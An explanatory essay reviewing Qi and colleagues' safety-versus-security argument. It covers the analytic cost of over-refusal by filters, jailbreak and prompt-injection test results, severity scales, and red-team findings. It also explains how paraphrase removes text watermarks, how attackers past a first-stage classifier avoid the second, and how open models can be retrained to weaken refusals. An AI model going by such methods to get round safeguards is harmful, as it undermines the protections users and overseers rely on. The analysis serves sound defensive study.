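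OpenAI's *Path to Astra* reports that in a set of jailbreak tests on cyberattacks, GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59% of requests and its successor, GPT-6 Astra, refused 91.5%. Some of that gap may come from how OpenAI builds such tests. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), attacker models wrote the prompts in the company's fixed jailbreak tests to defeat earlier GPT models, so low scores for those models are expected. OpenAI also tests the new model against attackers that played no part in Astra's training, and Astra improved on those tests as well.

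Even a very high average can mislead, because attackers can try more than once. On OpenAI's tests of prompt injection through outside material, the share of attempts that the model resisted rose from 96.23% to 99.79% with Astra. If every attempt had the same independent chance of success, an attacker would need about 18 tries for an even chance of getting through at the earlier rate and about 330 at the later one. That is a large improvement, but a script could easily make 330 attempts. OpenAI's multi-turn jailbreak tests use a stricter measure that accounts for repetition, in which the model passes at a budget of $n$ attempts only if it avoids giving unsafe help in all $n$.

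The case study's main point still holds up well, but its division of labour already looks dated. OpenAI now combines safety and security work in training. An automated attacker called GPT-Red tries to subvert the model, which learns to resist while still completing legitimate tasks. Anthropic supplements trained refusals with classifiers, access controls and later monitoring of use, so an attacker who talks the model out of a refusal may still face other barriers. A team that handled only alignment or only defence would struggle to judge how well either arrangement works.

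### Jailbreaks that yield nothing useful

Some critics of jailbreak research accept that attackers can defeat refusals but question why this matters. Their usual example is a chatbot tricked into explaining how to build a bomb. The instructions tend to be naive and impractical, so the critics argue that nobody is in more danger than before.

Qi and colleagues reply that the refusal is a critical property of the system, so an attacker who defeats it has caused a security failure whether or not the instructions work. They call the contest between attackers and defenders of refusals a "self-contained security game". They accept that the hazards from jailbroken models in 2024 were moderate, but argue that the work was worth doing then because the hazards would grow as models became more capable.

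The argument against is that time and money are limited and should go where the harm is. Anthropic took roughly this view in 2026 when it published a draft scale for the severity of jailbreaks that help with cyberattacks. Assessors score a jailbreak on how far it takes attackers beyond their existing tools, how many tasks it works for, how much effort it takes to turn into an attack, and how easily someone could find it. The total gives a level from 0 to 4, and each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. A jailbreak that adds nothing to what attackers can already do scores 0 without further assessment. The bomb instructions in the critics' example would presumably score 0 on a similar scale.

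Anthropic illustrates the scale with Log4Shell, a serious software flaw that became public in December 2021. If a jailbreak had led a model to discover the flaw that month, when no other tool could, the finding would have been severe. A jailbreak that leads a model to the same flaw today scores zero because every security scanner already detects it. The model does the same thing in both cases, but attackers now have other ways to find the flaw.

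This example also shows a weakness in the view that effort should follow harm. The amount of harm changes over time, and work on a defence that takes years to develop has to begin before the harm is obvious. Attack techniques can also outlast the model they first worked on. OpenAI retests new models against jailbreaks that testers found in earlier periods, which would be pointless if old attacks never worked on new models.

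The security view also has a gap, because somebody must first decide which properties are critical. That decision takes a judgement about harm, even if studying attacks on those properties does not. Qi and colleagues list the standing instructions that developers give a chatbot among the things that may need to stay confidential. Anthropic publishes its own instructions and leaves techniques for extracting them off its severity scale. A researcher could still study attacks on their secrecy as a valid security game, but Anthropic would have little to protect.

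The harm a broken safeguard could cause has changed a great deal since 2024. Anthropic judges, with some uncertainty, that its underlying model could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known chemical or biological weapon. It does not think the model could replace the rare experts needed to develop a new one. With safeguards off, the model turned known crashes in the Firefox 147 browser into full working exploits in 245 of 250 trials, compared with 131 for Opus 5. The test left out some of the protections that surround the browser's code in normal use, so these were not complete attacks on real users. OpenAI rates GPT-6 Astra "Critical" for cybersecurity, meaning that with the right tools and access the model can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step.

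Safeguards have improved over the same period, as AISI's tests showed. Two outside firms tested Fable 5.1 for Anthropic. One spent about 74 hours and sent more than 6,500 requests. It found no universal jailbreak, meaning one that works across a range of harmful requests, and got no complete exploit from Fable 5.1 alone. Four sessions ended in a working exploit that the model had contributed to, but Anthropic expects that less capable models could have produced comparable results unaided. The other firm's automated attacker asked the model 200 harmful or borderline questions and got useful information on two, both borderline. Anthropic commissioned these tests and does not expect its classifiers to be perfect, but they are much harder to break than the refusals of 2023.

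On most interfaces, when a classifier flags a request to Fable 5.1 about hacking, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead. An attacker who defeats the classifier therefore gains the difference in hacking ability between the two models. Given the Firefox results, the classifier's integrity probably matters a lot, though it would hardly matter if the new model were no better at hacking than the old one.

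On the whole, Qi and colleagues were right to want this research done early. Their prediction of rising hazards has come true, at least for cyberattacks, and developers who had waited for proof of harm would have started late. But not every jailbreak is important, so a company deciding which reports to fix first needs something like Anthropic's scale. Even with a scale, people will argue about individual cases. SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak* reports that in June 2026 a hacker claimed to have jailbroken Fable 5 shortly after its launch, and Anthropic answered that it was not a real jailbreak.

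### Assuming that a report on safety covers security

A reader may also take frequent mentions of "safety" in a developer's report as a sign that the developer has considered attackers. Qi and colleagues argue, citing a word search, that the technical reports for leading language models often give security little attention. In Meta's 2023 report on Llama 2, "safety" appears 299 times and "security" five times, each time in a general sense unrelated to the security of AI. Meta let anyone download and retrain Llama 2, so its users had particular reason to ask how well its refusals would withstand an attack.

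The ratio of about sixty to one is good evidence of how Meta's researchers framed their work but poor evidence of what they tested, because a report can describe attacks at length under "red teaming", "robustness" or "adversarial prompts" without using the word "security". In recent system cards, for example, OpenAI puts jailbreaks and prompt injection in a chapter called "Robustness", and Anthropic puts prompt injection in one called "Agentic safety". A word search can also overcount. Anthropic's card uses "cybersecurity" many times to discuss what the model could do to other people's computers, which is a safety matter under Qi and colleagues' definitions. Their remark that none of the five uses of "security" in the Llama 2 report concerned AI security is more informative than the count, because it required reading each use in context.

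A better check is whether a developer reports separate results for plain requests and for attacks. xAI began doing so in 2025. For its *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025), the company wrote thousands of requests for help with serious crimes, in six languages, and used another model to judge the refusals. It then repeated the test with jailbreaks added to the same requests. The *Grok 4 Fast Model Card* (2025) has separate rows for plain requests, requests with a jailbreak, and prompt injection. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* lists results from some of the company's internal safety evaluations and explains that these are automated and do not come from red teaming.

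| Developer and model | Results without a deliberate attack | Results under attack |
|---|---|---|
| xAI, Grok 4 Fast | Plain requests for help with crimes | The same requests with jailbreaks added; prompt injection |
| Google DeepMind, Gemini 3.1 Pro | Automated safety tests, scored as a change from an earlier model | Red teaming is not part of the listed safety scores |
| OpenAI, GPT-6 Astra | Difficult conversations based on real use | Fixed and adaptive jailbreaks; prompt injection |
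| Anthropic, Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 | Plainly harmful requests; harmless requests on sensitive topics | Automated attackers; outside testers; prompt injection |

The complaint that developers seldom discuss attacks systematically no longer applies to OpenAI, Anthropic or xAI. Google DeepMind's scores are harder to use because they are percentage changes from an earlier model, and readers can't work out from those how often either model fails.

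The table makes the separation look cleaner than it is. OpenAI chose its "ordinary" conversations because existing models handled them badly, and it warns that the error rates do not represent average use. Its tests for users under 18, in the same chapter, include some adversarial examples. Anthropic's chapter on harmful requests includes long conversations in which a simulated user gradually steers the model towards a harmful result, and that user is an adversary by most definitions. Neither company's figures measure the average failure rate in everyday use, which a safety engineer would want.

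xAI's design makes for the clearest comparison, because the two sets of requests differ only in the attack. With its reasoning turned on, Grok 4 Fast had an answer rate of 0.00 both with and without jailbreaks. At two decimal places, that could still mean a few answers in every thousand requests. And adding jailbreaks to a list of requests is a milder test than an adaptive attack. A later xAI model, Grok 4.5, proved cheap to break in FAR.AI's ranking.

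Readers cannot make the same comparison with Anthropic's figures, because Anthropic ran its harmful-request tests without the extra safeguards it uses in production but left those safeguards on when it tested Fable 5.1 against hacking attacks. The two results therefore do not show how much of the protection an attacker removes.

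## Can improving one weaken the other?

Separate tests show how a safeguard works for ordinary users and how it holds up under attack, but a change that improves one result may worsen the other. Qi and colleagues admit that safety and security can clash in this way. Their examples are marking AI-generated content (the paper's second case study) and image classifiers that become less accurate when developers train them to resist attack. Some of these conflicts have been proven mathematically. Others came from the methods of the time, and better engineering has greatly reduced several of them.

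### How a text watermark works

People may want to know whether a machine made a text or picture. Qi and colleagues treat telling them as a safety aim, because it lets people give informed consent and limits spam and misinformation. A developer can mark the output with a visible label or a hidden watermark.

A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or part of a word. At each step it gives every possible next token a probability and picks one at random, so likely tokens come up more often. One family of watermarks, which Zhang, Edelman and colleagues (2023), in *Watermarks in the Sand*, describe among others, interferes slightly with this choice. At each step a "green" list covers part of the vocabulary, and the model picks green tokens a little more often than it otherwise would. A reader notices nothing. A detector that can reconstruct the lists counts the green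 tokens and calculates how surprising the count is:

$$z=\frac{g-\gamma T}{\sqrt{T\gamma(1-\gamma)}}$$

Here $T$ is the number of tokens in the text, $g$ is the number of green tokens, and $\gamma$ is the share of the vocabulary on each list. A person who has never seen the lists will use about $\gamma T$ green tokens by chance. The denominator is the standard deviation, the typical size of a chance departure from $\gamma T$, so $z$ is how many standard deviations $g$ is above $\gamma T$.

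If each list covers half the vocabulary, an unmarked text of 200 tokens would contain about 100 green ones by chance, with a standard deviation of 7.1. A text with 130 green tokens therefore has a $z$ of 4.2, and an unmarked text would score that high less than once in 50,000 times. A text of 20 tokens with 13 green ones has the same 65% share, but its $z$ is only 1.3. Chance alone would produce 13 or more about 13% of the time, so short texts contain too little evidence to tell whether they are marked.

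Someone also has to choose the score at which the detector reports a watermark. Zhang and colleagues use 1.645, a standard cut-off that wrongly flags 5% of unmarked texts. A university that applied it to 10,000 honest essays would accuse about 500 students. With a cut-off of 4, the university would probably accuse none of them, but it would miss more machine-written essays.

According to Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026), the company uses a related method for its new models. It is a version of SynthID-Text, which Google DeepMind published in 2024, and it has no favoured list. A random number generator would normally settle the choice between, say, "overcast" and "grey", but this method replaces the generator with a secret key and the last few words. Anyone with the key can check whether the words match the key's output more often than they would by chance.

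Watermarks that alter a model's word choice appear to affect readers very little, although some critics argued that any such interference must make the writing worse. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #109*, summarises the reply of Kalina Bontcheva, who co-chaired the drafting of the EU's code on marking. She said that quality suffers only in very short texts, and that the drafters set a threshold of 200 tokens, roughly 150 words, after talking to the main developers. Google DeepMind also tested its watermark on part of the live traffic to its Gemini chatbot and found no statistically significant change in users' ratings.

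Text is harder to watermark where the wording is fixed. After "Isaac Newton's most famous work was called Principia", only "Mathematica" is correct, so a signal can't be hidden in the choice of word. Factual passages and computer code therefore carry weaker watermarks than essays do.

Ordinary editing weakens the signal too. If an editor replaces half the tokens in the 200-token example, about 115 of the 200 will be green and $z$ falls to 2.1, too low for a cautious cut-off. The same editing of a 1,000-token text would leave a score of 4.7. (Both figures are slightly generous, because changing one word can also alter the list for the next.)

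Honest users can also get a watermark they did not expect. Axios' *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* (2026) points out that press officers who use Claude to tidy or translate their own drafts could add an AI watermark to them. Anthropic expects light proofreading to leave too few of Claude's words for detection, but a translation carries the watermark because Claude chooses every word. The watermark can show that Claude probably contributed to a text, but not whether Claude wrote it or heavily edited it.

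### Why it cannot stop everyone

These watermarks are informative as long as nobody tries hard to remove them. Zhang and colleagues asked whether a better design could also withstand a determined attacker. They call a watermark strong if no attacker with realistic computing power can remove it without making the text or image significantly worse. A weak watermark only has to survive a specified set of changes, such as copying and pasting or limited editing.

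Their result depends on two assumptions. The attacker must be able to judge whether one response to a request is as good as another. The attacker must also be able to make small random changes that have a reasonable chance of preserving quality, and a long series of such changes must be able to reach a wide range of good responses. Under these assumptions, Zhang and colleagues prove that strong watermarking is impossible. Let $Q(x,y)$ be the quality of response $y$ to request $x$. Given a watermarked $y$, the attacker can efficiently find another response $y'$ such that

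$$Q(x,y')\geq Q(x,y)$$

and the detector, with high probability, finds no watermark in $y'$. The attacker does not need the secret key, and does not even need to know which watermark the developer used.

The need to avoid false alarms makes the theorem less surprising. A detector that rarely flags human writing must treat most good essays on a subject as unmarked, so marked essays are a small share of the good ones. That leaves many unmarked essays to find, and someone who wants a passable one can use any that would earn the same grade, even if it makes different points.

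Qi and colleagues put this a little differently, writing that every watermarked document has an unwatermarked equivalent with the same meaning. Zhang and colleagues guarantee equal quality, but the meaning may change. That change matters less to a spammer than to someone who must reproduce a particular statement. When Zhang and colleagues tested their result on three text watermarks, average detection scores fell below 1.645, and another AI model judged the altered texts only slightly worse.

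Both assumptions could fail in particular cases. If a request has exactly one good answer, there is no other answer to find, but there is also no room for a watermark. Zhang and colleagues expect the assumptions to become easier to meet as models improve, since a model that can write a good answer can usually recognise one. If the assumptions hold, this is a proved limit on watermarks that a cleverer design cannot avoid.

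A weak watermark can still be useful. Zhang and colleagues mention that it can help keep AI-generated text out of training data and make misinformation more expensive or inconvenient to produce. Many people who post AI-generated pictures don't try to hide their origin, and a watermark that survives ordinary sharing will identify those pictures.

### Laws that ask for both

Qi and colleagues think policymakers have confused these two uses. They say legislators write rules well suited to informing the public, then expect the same rules to solve the much harder problem of people who hide what they are doing. They cite no law as an example in the case study. The European Union and California have since brought marking rules into force, so readers can check the claim against the wording of those rules.

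Article 50(2) of the EU's AI Act requires developers to mark synthetic audio, images, video and text so that software can detect it, using methods that are "effective, interoperable, robust and reliable as far as this is technically feasible". In its guidelines on the article, the European Commission (2026) says the purpose is to inform people by helping them tell AI-generated content from other content and verify its origin. But the Commission also brings in security by defining "robust" to cover adversarial attacks as well as common alterations. Under the guidelines, developers need not use a method that does not yet exist or is not available on the market.

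The European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (2026) gives the detail. Independent experts drafted it, and developers may sign it to help show that they comply. It handles the distinction better than Qi and colleagues might have expected. Signatories promise to maintain performance under both ordinary alterations and attacks as far as feasible, but the code sets different duties for each. They must make their marks and detectors robust to ordinary alterations, such as compression, cropping, screenshots and paraphrasing. For attacks, they must assess how well the marks resist copying, removal and tampering, and choose plausible threats to test against.

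Text is hard to watermark reliably even without an attacker. The code lists paraphrasing and translating text into another language and back as typical processing, yet Anthropic accepts that a complete rewrite removes its watermark. The drafters seem to have anticipated this problem. For most content, the code requires both a watermark and digitally signed information attached to the file, but it accepts a watermark alone for plain text, which has nowhere to attach that information. It also lets developers restrict text detectors to verified experts, such as researchers and journalists, because the results may mislead others.

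The EU duties have applied since 2 August 2026. According to the law firm Reed Smith, the Commission and the board of national representatives that advises it found the code adequate in July. Faegre Drinker, another law firm, notes that systems already on the market had until 2 December 2026 to comply with the marking duty, and that fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover. Signing the code remains voluntary. Anthropic, which has signed it, counts about 190 signatories.

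The California Legislature's *California AI Transparency Act* (2024), amended in 2025, took effect on the same day as the EU duties. It covers images, video and audio from generative AI systems with more than a million monthly users, but does not require marks in text, where watermarks are weakest. Developers must include in the content a hidden disclosure that is "permanent or extraordinarily difficult to remove", again as far as this is technically feasible. Unlike the EU code, the statute does not distinguish removal by an ordinary user's software from removal by an attacker, and a reader who missed the feasibility condition might well expect the marks to withstand attackers.

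The people promoting the law claim less than that. *California's Landmark AI Transparency Law Took Effect August 1* (Office of Senator Josh Becker, 2026) says the law makes deception more difficult, but accepts that transparency alone cannot prevent election misinformation or fraud. *Commission publishes guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers* (European Commission, 2026) likewise refers to reducing the risk of deception. Marks can reduce that risk by catching careless deceivers, even if they stop no skilled ones.

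The confusion that Qi and colleagues describe is therefore hard to find in these two laws, whose drafters clearly knew that marks have limits. It seems more likely among people who use the detectors. Someone who finds no watermark in a suspicious article may conclude that a person wrote it. Anthropic warns against this because its detector cannot confirm human authorship or recognise text from another company's model.

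### Accuracy given up for robustness

A watermark can still benefit honest users even though it cannot achieve its security goal. Developers of image classifiers face a harder choice, because the methods that help a classifier resist attacks can make it worse for everyone else.

Adversarial training is the usual example of a security measure that can weaken safety. With ordinary training, the photograph classifier built by Mądry and colleagues labelled 95.2% of normal test images correctly, but only 3.5% under attack. Adversarial training raised accuracy under attack to 45.8% but lowered accuracy on normal images to 87.3%. If all mistakes are equally harmful, the adversarially trained model does better overall only when attackers have altered more than about 16% of the images, and few systems face attack that often. A developer might still prefer that model, because a mistake that an attacker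 chooses, such as misreading one particular stop sign, can do more damage than a random one.

Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, showed why such a conflict can be unavoidable. They imagined a classifier that chooses between two classes, $+1$ and $-1$, using one strong clue and many faint ones. Suppose the strong clue is right 95% of the time and there are 10,000 faint clues. Each faint clue is a number that averages 0.03 in the direction of the correct class, with random noise of standard deviation 1, so on its own it is barely better than a coin toss. But averaging all 10,000 reduces the standard deviation of the noise to 0.01, so the average points to the correct class about 99.9% of the time. A classifier trained for accuracy will therefore rely on the faint clues.

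If an attacker shifts every clue by 0.06, the strong clue barely changes, because it is either $+1$ or $-1$. But the faint clues now average 0.03 in the wrong direction, so a classifier that relies on them is wrong about 99.9% of the time. A classifier that uses only the strong clue remains 95% accurate with or without the attack.

No cleverer way of combining the clues avoids the problem. If the strong clue is right with probability $p$, which is at least one half, and a classifier is wrong on a share $\delta$ of ordinary inputs, then Tsipras and colleagues prove that

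$$\text{accuracy under attack}\;\leq\;\frac{p}{1-p}\,\delta$$

A classifier can be right more often than the strong clue only if it goes against that clue when the faint ones point the other way. The attacker makes the faint clues point the other way in cases where the strong clue is right. With $p=0.95$, a classifier that is 99% accurate on ordinary inputs can be at most 19% accurate under attack, and one that is 99.9% accurate on ordinary inputs can be at most 1.9% accurate under attack.

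The proof applies to this invented problem, and real photographs may be different. In *A Closer Look at Accuracy versus Robustness*, Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020) measured the distances between images in standard collections and found that images of different classes lay further apart than common attacks could move them. A classifier that is both accurate and robust on those images must therefore exist, although nobody had found a way to train one.

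Later results support this more hopeful view. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, used far more computing power and large numbers of artificial training images. On the same photograph collection, and against attackers who could change images by the same amount, their best classifier was right on about 93.7% of ordinary images and 73.7% under attack. It would make fewer mistakes overall than Mądry and colleagues' ordinary classifier once about 2% of images came from attackers. That comparison is somewhat generous to the newer classifier, since the best ordinary classifiers have improved as well. Even so, much of the loss that Qi and colleagues cite came from the methods available in 2018.

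Randomized smoothing also reduces accuracy on unaltered images, but it provides a guarantee against small changes. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, added random noise to many copies of an image, classified each copy and took a vote. If the winning label has a large enough majority, no change to the image below a calculated size can overturn it. More noise extends the guarantee to larger changes but obscures more of the image. On ImageNet photographs, accuracy without any attack was 67% at the lowest noise level they reported, 57% when they doubled the noise and 44% when they doubled it again. Certifying one image took about 100,000 noisy copies, so the method also required a great deal of computation.

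Adversarial training can also weaken a model in ways that average accuracy on familiar images may not show. Moayeri, Banihashem and Feizi (2022), in *Explicit Tradeoffs between Adversarial and Natural Distributional Robustness*, tested 20 adversarially trained models on five collections of images and found that they relied on backgrounds more than ordinarily trained models did. A classifier that recognises cows partly by the grass around them may fail when a cow is on a beach. A security test would miss this failure because it involves no attack, but safety engineers worry about such changes in conditions.

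### Refusing too much

Stronger safeguards often make language models refuse harmless requests, a problem called over-refusal. For example, a chemistry student and a poisoner may ask about the same compound. A filter scores how dangerous each request looks, and the developer chooses the score at which to block it. Lowering that threshold stops more attackers but also turns away more students. Changing the threshold reduces one kind of mistake only by increasing the other, so reducing both requires a better filter.

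*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025), a paper from Anthropic, reports that classifiers screening a model's inputs and outputs cut the success rate of a large set of synthetic jailbreaks from 86% to 4.4%. But the share of real user traffic that the system refused rose by 0.38 percentage points, and running it took 23.7% more computing power. An earlier version resisted attackers well but refused too many harmless requests to be practical.

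Even an increase of 0.38 percentage points can affect many harmless requests, because they vastly outnumber dangerous ones. Suppose 100 requests in a million are dangerous. The filter would stop about 96 of them and wrongly block about 3,800 harmless ones, or roughly 40 for each dangerous request it stopped. Many of the harmless requests would come from biologists, nurses and students, whose ordinary work resembles what the filter is designed to block.

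In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) reduced both refusals and computation. They reported a refusal rate of 0.05% on real traffic, which in the same example would mean about five harmless requests blocked for each dangerous one. They also cut computation to a fortieth of what a simpler design needed to run a full classifier over every exchange. Most of the saving comes from using two stages. A classifier that needs little computation checks everything and passes only suspicious exchanges to a more demanding one. If the first adds 1% to the computation for an answer, the second adds 24%, and only one exchange in 20 needs both, the average increase is 2.2%. But an attacker who gets past the first classifier never meets the second, so the quality of the first matters a great deal.

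Developers can also reduce the harm from each mistake. For instance, when the classifier wrongly flags a programmer's request, Fable 5.1 falls back to an older model, so the programmer still gets an answer, though probably a worse one.

Engineering has greatly reduced over-refusal, but better classifiers will not remove the conflict entirely because honest and dishonest people sometimes ask for the same things. If an honest user and a criminal send the same words, a filter that uses only those words must treat them alike. To tell them apart, the developer needs other information, such as the account's history or proof that the user works at a hospital, and collecting it somewhat reduces users' privacy and convenience.

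### Openness and secrecy

Developers also have to decide how much to tell outsiders about their safeguards. Outsiders who examine a safeguard find faults that the developer missed. Tramèr and colleagues broke thirteen published defences. If the designers had kept those defences secret, they would have looked sound for longer, and people might have relied on them. But a description that helps an honest tester also helps an attacker. Governments already knew this difficulty from nuclear cooperation.

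Watermark detectors are a small example. A public detector lets anyone check a text or picture, but it also lets a forger test whether an attempt at deception has worked. California requires a free public detector but allows reasonable limits on access to address demonstrable security risks. The EU code requires free public access in most cases, calls for extra protection where uncontrolled access could compromise the marks, and encourages developers to limit how often each user can query the detector.

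Cryptographers have long addressed part of this problem with Kerckhoffs's principle, which holds that a system should remain secure even if the enemy knows everything about it except the key. Watermarking follows this principle. Google DeepMind published the method that Anthropic adapted, so researchers can look for mistakes in it, while Anthropic keeps its own key secret. This makes much of the conflict avoidable, but it does not restore the guarantee that Zhang and colleagues ruled out, because their theorem covers watermarks with secret keys.

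A developer can also give confidential details to testers, as Anthropic did when it hired outside firms to attack Fable 5.1. Attackers learn less that way, but the developer chooses the testers and may influence what they publish.

Releasing a model for anyone to download makes the choice much starker. Independent researchers can examine it without permission, but anyone can also retrain it to weaken its refusals, and the developer cannot take back the copies. The marking rules have the same problem. Under the EU code, developers of open-source models need only advise users in the documentation not to tamper with the information attached to files. California requires a developer to revoke a licence within 96 hours of discovering that a licensee has disabled the required disclosures. That may deter a company, but it is unlikely to deter an anonymous user.

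In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) removed material about biological threats from the training data to leave little dangerous knowledge for an attacker to recover. The filtered models withstood retraining on up to 300 million tokens of text about biological threats, with no measurable loss in their other abilities. But they could still use dangerous information supplied in the prompt, so the protection is weaker against an attacker who can find the missing material elsewhere.

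## What do nuclear power, aviation and medical devices show?

Qi and colleagues support their case for naming both safety and security as objectives with precedents from nuclear power, aviation and medical devices. These industries had to deal with both accidents and attackers long before AI developers faced jailbreaks. Nuclear power and aviation developed separate arrangements for accidents and attacks. Medical device makers worked under safety rules for years before the US regulator told them in detail how to prepare for attackers.

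### Nuclear power

Safety engineers at a nuclear plant prepare for floods, worn-out equipment and operator mistakes, while security staff prepare for thieves who want plutonium and saboteurs who want to release radiation. *A Systems View of Nuclear Security and Nuclear Safety*, a 2023 report by two expert groups that advise the International Atomic Energy Agency, describes how governments came to regulate these dangers separately.

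Until 1986, most governments regarded nuclear safety as each country's own business. Then the Chernobyl accident spread radioactive material across borders, and in less than a year states agreed on two conventions, one on notifying other countries of an accident and one on helping affected countries respond. Conventions on the safety of power plants and of nuclear waste followed in the 1990s.

The security treaties grew out of the fear that somebody would steal nuclear material for a bomb. The first, which entered into force in 1987, set out how to protect shipments between countries. It also established that states should protect material at home, but not how. In 2005, states strengthened that treaty and adopted another on nuclear terrorism. Unlike the safety conventions, these treaties require governments to criminalize certain acts and to look for missing material.

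Experts sometimes assumed that safety measures would also protect against attackers. Hospitals and factories use sealed capsules of radioactive material, and the prevailing view was that the most radioactive ones were "self-protected", since anyone who stole one would risk a dangerous dose. Precautions against accidental contact therefore seemed sufficient. That view changed with the rise of terrorism, because some attackers are willing to be hurt. Qi and colleagues warn of a similar mistake in AI, where a developer trusts a model's refusals even though only ordinary users have encountered them.

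The two fields also divide responsibility differently. For safety, the plant's operator works out a "design basis accident", a severe accident that the plant must withstand without unacceptable releases of radiation, and the regulator reviews the analysis. For security, the government defines a "design basis threat", an official threat model that specifies how many attackers the plant must be able to resist, what weapons and explosives they carry, what they know and whether they have inside help. The operator can analyze its own equipment, but it has no intelligence service to identify the armed groups active in the region. If the attackers are stronger than the design basis threat, the state may have to send more forces.

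Safety measures can help or hinder security, and vice versa. The containment structure around a reactor keeps radioactive material in after an accident and keeps attackers out. But barriers that delay intruders can also delay emergency crews or trap staff who need to escape, according to IAEA slides. Safety and security can also conflict over secrecy, because being open about faults is essential to safety, but revealing details of guards and locks helps thieves.

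The advisers recommend that policymakers consider safety and security together when they write laws, that the IAEA develop one glossary for both, and that assessors develop a combined method of analysis. For institutions, they ask mainly that separate bodies cooperate properly, and do not recommend that every country merge them. Canada, Sweden, the United Kingdom and the United States each gave safety and security to one regulator, while Australia and France used two. The IAEA itself has been slow to combine the two fields. It still publishes safety standards and security guidance in separate series, with five specialist committees for safety and one for security. In 2009 a joint task force outlined a long-term plan to merge the series, but this had not happened by 2023.

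This history supports the claim that accidents and adversaries each need separate attention, but it gives less support to the idea that naming both safety and security as objectives solves the problem. The nuclear industry had done that for decades, and its advisers still found that the people responsible for safety and those responsible for security needed to work together more closely.

### Sharing techniques with rivals

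Clear names matter more when governments negotiate, because each side has to know what it is offering. Qi and colleagues rely on a 2024 study by Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University and a co-author of their paper. The study examines American decisions about whether to help other nuclear powers, including rivals, keep their weapons safe and secure. The United States had good reason to help because an accidental or unauthorised explosion in another country could have been disastrous for everyone.

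As Qi and colleagues summarise the study, the United States often found safety techniques easier to share because information about security could expose weaknesses in its own systems. If American engineers explain how to stop a warhead from detonating in a fire, a rival gains a safer warhead but little that would help it attack American ones. If they explain how their locks and guards work, the rival also learns what a thief would have to defeat. Negotiators therefore had to establish which techniques an agreement covered before deciding what to disclose.

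The history of civilian nuclear power fits this account. The IAEA's advisers report that the need to keep physical protection confidential limited how much information countries exchanged about it, and the first international recommendations on it did not appear until 1972.

But governments can share some knowledge about security, even though they must withhold the rest. One of the best-known security techniques is the permissive action link, a coded lock that prevents anyone from arming a weapon without authorisation. In 1962 the Pentagon's general counsel, John McNaughton, discussed such locks in a public speech, so Soviet officials could learn of the idea without learning how to defeat an American lock. Cryptographers and watermark designers also publish principles while keeping the details secret.

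### One word for two ideas

The distinction is hard to keep in translation. Chinese *anquan* and Russian *bezopasnost* can each mean safety or security. Four of the six official languages of the United Nations use one word for both, according to *Lost in Translation*, a conference poster by the nuclear security specialists Donnelly, Hazel and colleagues (2020). They write that international meetings on nuclear security often stall while participants try to work out what the term means.

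Translators have tried to solve this by adding an adjective. In Russian, nuclear security becomes "physical" nuclear *bezopasnost*, and safety gets the adjective "radiation". A newcomer could not guess from either phrase that one concerns deliberate acts and the other accidents. Donnelly and colleagues also think that the word "physical" can distort policy by leading people to focus on guards, gates and guns rather than on dishonest employees and careful record-keeping. This is their judgement as practitioners, and they do not measure how often it happens. They recommend avoiding the word "security" where possible and writing "protection against malicious acts", which translators can put into any language.

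Having separate words for safety and security does not guarantee clarity either. *The Language of Nuclear Security* (Homan, Rane and colleagues, 2023) reports that Turkey's atomic energy authority used *güvenlik* for safety and *emniyet* for security, while the foreign and defence ministries used them the other way round. *Güvenlik* is the more common word, and each institution apparently used it for the danger it worried about most. English usage is not always clearer. Homan and colleagues found 74 English pages about nuclear security in Turkey. About 35 used "security" accurately, 14 used it unclearly or wrongly, and the rest gave too little context to judge.

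Rivals can nevertheless agree on definitions if they spend enough time on them. The five nuclear-weapon states known as the P5 (China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States) published a shared glossary in 2015. A working group then met in Beijing and London to revise it, and the new edition, P5 (2022), has a chapter on nuclear safety and security.

Qi and colleagues fear a similar misunderstanding in talks on AI. The United States might propose an agreement on "AI safety" that is meant to include defence against attackers, and other countries might object that safety and security are separate subjects in every other field. A Chinese negotiator who hears "safety" as *anquan* could also assume that security is included when the Americans have left it out.

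The Chinese word *anquan* means both safety and security, and Chinese AI standards also give it a political meaning that neither English word normally has. In December 2024, leading Chinese AI companies signed a pledge whose title uses *anquan* once where the English version has "AI safety and security". China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025) compares the pledge with Chinese technical standards on the same subject, which ten of the 17 signatories helped to write. The standards list 31 risks, starting with violations of "core socialist values", such as undermining national unity. Some of the other risks match international concerns. But two governments could agree on what counts as an accident or an attack and still disagree about whether a chatbot that discusses Taiwanese democracy is safe.

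These questions became practical in September 2026 when, according to Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026), China and the United States agreed to hold a dialogue on AI, with a round planned for November, and to set up a communication channel for "AI-related incidents". A few days earlier, *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (Lim and Kok, 2026) had described a proposal for the two countries to notify each other of AI incidents that threaten national security.

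"Incident" could cover an AI agent breaking into a foreign company's computers during a test, or the theft of a powerful model's weights. A government might report the first promptly, as it would a nuclear accident that affects its neighbours. Reporting the theft would mean admitting that a laboratory's defences had failed, possibly to the country it suspects. If Ding's account also holds for AI, the negotiators will find it easier to agree on accidents than on thefts. They should follow Donnelly and colleagues' advice to describe the events they mean, since the term "safety incident" could leave each side expecting reports of different events.

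### Cockpit doors

Qi and colleagues contrast aviation safety standards, which cover aircraft and their operation, with security measures such as passenger screening, reinforced cockpit doors and armed officers on board. Safety and security require different experts and different ways of judging success. Regulators usually expect designers of large airliners to show that a failure that would destroy the plane should occur less than about once in a billion flight hours. No one can set a comparable figure for hijackings, because they depend on what attackers choose to do.

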